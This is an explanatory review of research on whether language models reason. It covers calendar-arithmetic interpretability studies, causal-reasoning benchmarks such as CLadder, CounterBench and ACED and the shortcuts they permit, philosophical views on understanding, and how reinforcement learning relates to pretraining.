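The two calendar studies are compatible if a model uses the circle of months to recognise the month and then adds with numbers. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the month's own position, in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues examined the end of the prompt, after the model had copied the month there. On this reading, the first study shows that the circle is an input to the calculation, and the second shows that the calculation itself uses different circles. Changing the answer by patching a circle therefore does not establish that the model computes by moving around that circle.

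If this is right, something between the two has to turn a position on the circle of months into the number 8. Engels and colleagues kept only the circle at the month's position and could still steer the answer, so the circle alone may be enough for this conversion. Neither study traces how the conversion happens. Feucht and colleagues also leave open how the later layers turn 14 into February, the step where many of the errors seem to arise.

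The two studies' accuracy results are harder to reconcile. In the first study, Llama 3 8B got 143 of the 144 month prompts right. The month's number and the delay add up to more than 12 in 78 of those prompts, so it got at least 77 of these right. In the second study, Llama 3.1 8B had considerable trouble with such questions. But on weekdays, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92% and Llama 3 8B scored 59%.

Differences in wording and scoring could explain much of this. Engels and colleagues compared only the scores of valid answers, such as the names of the twelve months. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on months fell from 81% to 19% when the question was about a pregnant woman's due date. Llama 3 8B may also have turned sums into months more reliably than Llama 3.1 8B, or used another method, such as rotation.

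Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and do not claim that others use the same mechanism, so their findings may not apply to Mistral 7B. They also tested only counting forwards, and the model might use different neurons for a question such as "What month is four months before July?" To find out whether any of these models adds by rotating the circle of months, researchers could repeat the patching between sums and months on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the prompts that Engels and colleagues used. If a model's addition produced a position among the twelve months, two questions with the answer March should be indistinguishable after patching, even if their sums were 3 and 15.

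## How to tell reasoning from its appearance

Llama 3.1 8B sometimes adds correctly and then names the wrong month, so a wrong answer can hide a sound calculation. A right answer can also hide the lack of one. To find out whether a model reasoned its way to an answer, researchers therefore need more than the answer itself. Four criteria follow from the differences between recall, shortcuts and structured computation:

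- **Success on new cases.** The model answers questions that its training text did not answer, even in other words, and on which familiar surface patterns give no help.
- **Sensitivity to the information that matters.** The answer changes when a relevant fact changes, and stays the same when only the wording does.
- **An internal process that mirrors the problem.** The model forms the intermediate results that the problem calls for and uses them to produce the answer.
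- **Reuse across tasks.** The same process also works on other problems with the same structure.

People who accept all four criteria may still disagree about what counts as reasoning. The criteria are useful anyway because they help distinguish reasoning from recall, which fails on new cases, and from shortcuts, which eventually leave out something that matters.

Formal causal questions are a good test case. The question should contain everything needed to answer it, a program can calculate the right answer, and invented names can prevent a model from relying on facts about the world learned in training.

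### The CLadder benchmark

The best-known test of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains, each question starts from a causal graph of binary variables. A program calculates the answer to a query about the graph, and a template turns the graph and the query into English. The 10,112 questions cover all three of Pearl's levels, and every answer is yes or no.

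In an example from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026), talent and effort both directly affect admission to elite institutions, and the correlation between them among admitted students is −0.66. The correct answer to whether talent affects effort among these students is no, because no chain of arrows in the causal graph leads from talent to effort. The correlation comes from looking only at students who got in.

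Suppose that half of all applicants are talented, half work hard, and the two qualities are unrelated. The institution admits anyone with at least one of them. Every admitted student without talent works hard, but only half of the talented ones do. The correlation between talent and hard work among admitted students is therefore −0.5, although neither quality affects the other. Statisticians call admission a *collider* because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from talent and hard work both point to it.

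In 2023, GPT-4 got 62% of the CLadder questions right, and 70% with CausalCoT, a prompt that told it to write down the graph, identify the type of question and work through the formula. Vamosi later tested two open *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78%, and Qwen3 32B scored 84%. When the two models debated their disagreements, their scores rose to 87% and 89%. Counterfactual questions were the hardest, at 68% and 72% before the debate. In earlier work that Vamosi cites, three trained graduate students got 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions.

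These gains may not reflect progress in causal reasoning, because CLadder has been public since 2023 and Vamosi could not rule out that both models had been trained on it.

### Surface patterns in the questions

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's own program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 scored 56% on these, and GPT-5.5, when allowed to reason before answering, scored 95%. They then tested a random forest, a simple statistical method in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Its only inputs were features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether phrases such as "increase" or "less likely" appeared. After training on some of the questions, it got 87% of the others right without being given the causal graph.

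The patterns come from the way the program writes questions. Many questions about an intervention give the chance of an outcome without the cause and with it, then ask whether the intervention would raise that chance. Some of these questions contain seven numbers, but comparing the first two nearly always gives the right answer. That comparison should not be enough in general, because a common cause can also make the two numbers differ, as wealth does for chocolate and Nobel laureates.

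Collider questions follow an even simpler pattern. The program prints a correlation but doesn't use it to determine the answer. The answer is always no if the question asks whether one quality affects the other, and always yes if it asks whether one does *not* affect the other.

Language models can learn such patterns from examples. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on public CLadder questions. All four scored above 80% on the new questions after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. Copies of the public questions are widespread, so newer commercial models may have learned the same patterns in training.

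The researchers also deleted information that a causal calculation should need. Removing the background and the causal graph, separately or together, lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities lowered accuracy further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

Trivial deletions sometimes had much larger effects. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never did so after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time.

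A high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning, because models can score well without it and their answers don't depend on the information that causal reasoning would use.

### Whether the models rely on those patterns

Clarke and colleagues go further and conclude that the models most likely exploit superficial patterns learned from CLadder data, but the evidence for this is weaker.

The deletions would also have little effect on a good reasoner if most questions can be answered without the graph. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that such questions are common in randomly generated causal problems. Comparing observed groups gave the exact answer to 74% of their questions about the average effect of an intervention, which they call "causally naive" questions. A statistician who had to answer yes or no without seeing the graph would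 also compare the two numbers. Some questions can be answered even without numbers, because two causes that meet at a collider have no effect on each other, whatever the probabilities are.

The scores by type of question also fit the explanation badly. The table uses figures from Clarke and colleagues, with the two language models reasoning before they answered:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
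|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactual with a certain outcome | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

Collider questions were the hardest for GPT-5.6 Sol, though they should have been the easiest if it had learned the program's patterns. It also did well on the counterfactual questions where the random forest did no better than chance. These figures do not rule out exposure to CLadder, because a language model might have learned other patterns that the forest's features cannot express. But they suggest that the models and the forest reach similar totals in different ways.

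Errors in the CLadder benchmark make its scores harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues checked 50 of its questions and found faults in eight. Five were ambiguous, two lacked necessary information and one had the wrong answer. In that one, 52% of cases are "zuph", and the chance of "uvzi" is 58% with zuph and 23% without. The overall chance of uvzi is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.41, but CLadder's answer is that uvzi is more likely than not, so a model that calculates correctly is marked wrong.

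### CounterBench and conflicting scores

If models had learned to reason about causes in general, success on CLadder should carry over to similar tests. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, wrote 1,200 counterfactual questions about things with invented names. In one of them, Blaf causes Ziklo, either of the two causes Trune, Trune causes Vork, and Vork causes Lumbo. Trune happened. Would Lumbo have happened without Ziklo? The standard method has three steps:

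1. **Abduction.** Work back from what happened. Trune requires Ziklo or Blaf, and Ziklo comes from Blaf, so Blaf must have happened.
2. **Action.** Remove Ziklo but keep Blaf, which does not depend on it.
3. **Prediction.** Blaf still causes Trune, so Lumbo still happens, and the answer is yes.

In the question, Blaf has a 20% chance of happening. Someone who skipped the first step, abduction, would use that figure and answer no. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that many tests of counterfactual reasoning let models skip abduction, which makes the models look better at it than they are.

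With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o got 53% of the CounterBench questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. A prompt that led GPT-4o through the three steps and a final check raised its score to 89%. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 98% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

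Clarke and colleagues found that every commercial model they tried scored close to chance on CounterBench, between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79%. The commercial models included GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done very well on CLadder.

This looks like strong evidence that the models cannot reason about counterfactuals, but other researchers got very different results with the same models. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, report scores between 77% and 86% for six frontier models on CounterBench. The last column below gives their figure for GPT-5.5 and figures from Dai and colleagues for the OLMo models:

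| Model and test | Clarke and colleagues | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B on CLadder | 55% | 74% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B on CLadder | 64% | 78% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B on CounterBench | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 on CounterBench | 50–52% | 84% |

Differences in prompting may explain much of the gap. Clarke and colleagues used a one-word prompt for the commercial models on CounterBench, which is a poor way to get a model to work through three steps. But prompting doesn't explain all of it, since GPT-5.5 stayed at chance even when it could reason first. The wording of the questions may also matter. Dai and colleagues consider the question about Lumbo ambiguous because "causes" has no precise meaning in it. For example, if Ziklo could also happen without Blaf, Trune might have depended on Ziklo alone.

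Clarke and colleagues chose the OLMo models because they were unlikely to have seen CLadder, and treated their low scores on it as typical of a model without exposure to the benchmark. But the OLMo models scored 74% and 78% under other conditions, which suggests that a model without exposure can do considerably better.

Millière and Buckner distinguish performance from competence, and point out that a person may pass a test without the ability it was meant to measure, or fail it despite having that ability, for example because of a lapse of attention. CLadder scores show the first problem, and CounterBench scores may show the second.

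### Harder tests from 2026

A better test would be designed so that shortcuts fail. In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigates a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has fallen. The agent has 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a fix. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is an unreliable guide. Each system also contains a trap, such as a hidden common cause, that can mislead an agent that relies on correlations.

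The agent succeeds if its fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its account of the causes is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with public weights each succeeded in less than 4%.

GPT-6 Astra's result is much better evidence of causal reasoning than a high CLadder score, because a model could rarely find a working fix through recall or by comparing correlations. But when a system had two independent causes, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix only 6% of the time.

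In an easier part of *ACED*, the questions specified which effect to examine. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of these questions right with one type of agent, while GPT-6 Astra got 62%. Answering a causal question and working out which question to ask therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

Wang and colleagues tested models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6 out of 100. The most common problem in weak answers was a missing or unsupported causal link. Half of the score depends on whether the answer states each of its causal links clearly, and the other half on whether it covers the points a good answer should include. The scores therefore measure how well an answer sets out its reasoning, and a model that had learned to write thorough explanations could score well without using those explanations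 to reach its conclusions.

Dai and colleagues tested whether models reuse a skill across forms by presenting the same kinds of causal problem as symbols, computer programs and stories. Qwen3 8B answered 35% of the symbolic questions correctly, but 20% of the stories and 16% of the programs. Training a related model, Qwen3 4B, on one form raised its accuracy by an average of 20 points on that form and 8 points on the other two. At least in small models, much of the skill depends on the form in which a problem is presented.

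Varied training transferred better. After Qwen3 8B was fine-tuned on about 67,000 questions in all three forms, its average score on seven other causal benchmarks rose from 60% to 69%.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single kind of evidence meets all four criteria:

| Evidence | New cases | Sensitivity | Internal process | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | Weak | No | No | No |
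| Score on new problems that defeat shortcuts | Yes | Partly | No | If the problems vary in form |
| Changing or deleting parts of a question | If the changes create new cases | Yes | No | No |
| Written chain of thought | No | No | Weak | No |
| Probing | No | No | Weak | No |
| Patching | No | Partly | Yes | If it works between tasks |

Written chains of thought and probing rank low because neither shows what the model used to reach its answer.

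The small networks trained on modular addition meet the first three criteria. They answer unseen sums correctly, their answers depend on both numbers, and changing the waves inside them changes those answers. They cannot show reuse because they have only one task. Llama 3.1 8B does show reuse, since the neurons it uses for ordinary sums also help it count months.

The evidence about causal reasoning in frontier models mostly concerns the first two criteria. Developers do not publish these models' weights, so outside researchers cannot patch the models while they answer a CLadder question. Butkus and Kriegeskorte altered causal relations inside a network, but only in one trained on a language they had invented. Researchers know much less about what happens inside a large model when it answers a causal question correctly than about what happens inside a small one when it adds.

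### A calculator and a recited proof

Even complete evidence about a model's internal process might not settle whether the model reasons. On one view, an answer that we can explain by the statistics of the training data has only the appearance of reasoning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) calls this the deflationary view and compares it to treating a language model as a "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The causal parrots argument is closely related.

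Two people can learn a proof from the same book and differ in whether they understand it. One may recite a valid proof that sounds reasoned without following it, and might recite the same steps even if somebody removed an essential assumption. The other may understand the proof, defend each step and adapt it to a new theorem. Since both learned from text, the first person's recitation is weaker evidence for the deflationary view than it seems.

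The origin of an ability is a poor guide to whether it is reasoning. A pocket calculator's abilities, for example, do not come from the statistics of text, yet few people would say that it reasons.

The deflationary view is stronger as a claim about what models have learned. If they have learned only shallow correlations, they will fail on new cases and ignore relevant changes. Researchers can test for these failures, and the claim is false for networks that have learned modular addition.

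The opposing position is that a mechanism can explain reasoning without showing that the reasoning isn't real, just as chemistry explains digestion without showing that food isn't really digested. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the "Re-description Fallacy", which is to assume that describing a model's activity as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication settles what the model can do.

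The calculator fits this position well. Its circuits explain how it adds, and it really does add, but whether adding counts as reasoning remains open. Some mechanisms do explain reasoning away, so it matters which mechanism researchers find. If we discovered that the person reciting the proof was only retrieving a memorised sequence of words, we would stop crediting them with having reasoned through it on that occasion.

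Beckmann and Queloz propose a graded view, though their subject is understanding and not reasoning as such. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers at Anthropic amplified it strongly, the model claimed to be the bridge.
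- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such concepts into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that connects them, as happens in grokking.

A model can have mechanisms at all these levels alongside memorised fragments and rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task, instead of whether language models understand in general.

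This fits the person reciting the proof, who may be using only memory but reason well about other things. It also fits Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes the Dallas prompt partly through the intermediate step of Texas and partly through a direct association.

The calculator is harder to fit into the graded view. The levels are supposed to build on each other, but the calculator has a compact rule for addition, which belongs to the highest level, without having the lower levels. It has no concept of anything the numbers might count. On the four criteria, it succeeds on new sums, responds to every digit and has an internal process that matches the problem. It also works equally well for apples and euros, but only after a person has turned the problem into numbers. Llama does this step itself when it converts August to 8.

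The graded view seems the most useful of the three positions for interpreting experiments, because it allows one answer to involve both a structured computation and a shortcut. But it leaves open how much the structured computation must contribute before we should call the answer reasoned.

### Training that rewards correct answers

Next-token prediction cannot fully explain current models, because developers also train them by *reinforcement learning*. In the simplest version, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution that resembles nothing in the training text.

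Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning or elicits reasoning that the pretrained model could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that it elicits existing reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts.

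Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%, one attempt will usually be enough, but the original model could already solve it.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the opposing view in *ProRL*. After longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the original model failed to solve however many times it tried.

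Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 70% of the time. The model will complete the whole solution in about 0.08% of attempts. If training raises the success rate to 98% per step, it will complete the solution in about 67% of attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now usually solves a problem that it almost never solved before.

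On either account, pretraining has to supply a starting point, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes produces. Causal relations learned from text and circuits for arithmetic may be part of that starting point. Reinforcement learning may then make the model use them more often, combine them over more steps, or check its work. *Executable Counterfactuals* describes reinforcement learning as a promising way to improve counterfactual reasoning. The high CLadder scores of reasoning models are therefore weak evidence of what prediction alone can teach.

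The two kinds of training are also hard to separate in practice. Vamosi tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which is an older Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of a much larger DeepSeek-R1. It therefore learned by imitating text that reinforcement learning had shaped. As more text written by models trained with reinforcement learning enters training data, even a model trained only to predict text may learn methods that reinforcement learning helped to produce.

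### A proof that nobody had written

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

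The proof is about as clear an example of success on new cases as there could be. It gives no direct evidence about the models' internal process, so it cannot show whether they used anything like the circles and circuits that researchers have found in smaller networks. The proof also can't be attributed to prediction alone, because developers train current models on more than prediction.

The result is a serious problem for the recall explanation. The models could not have memorised the proof, because none existed. They could have recalled definitions, earlier theorems and standard techniques, as mathematicians do, but they still had to combine these to establish something new. A shortcut that only made the text look like a proof would also have failed, since Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow.
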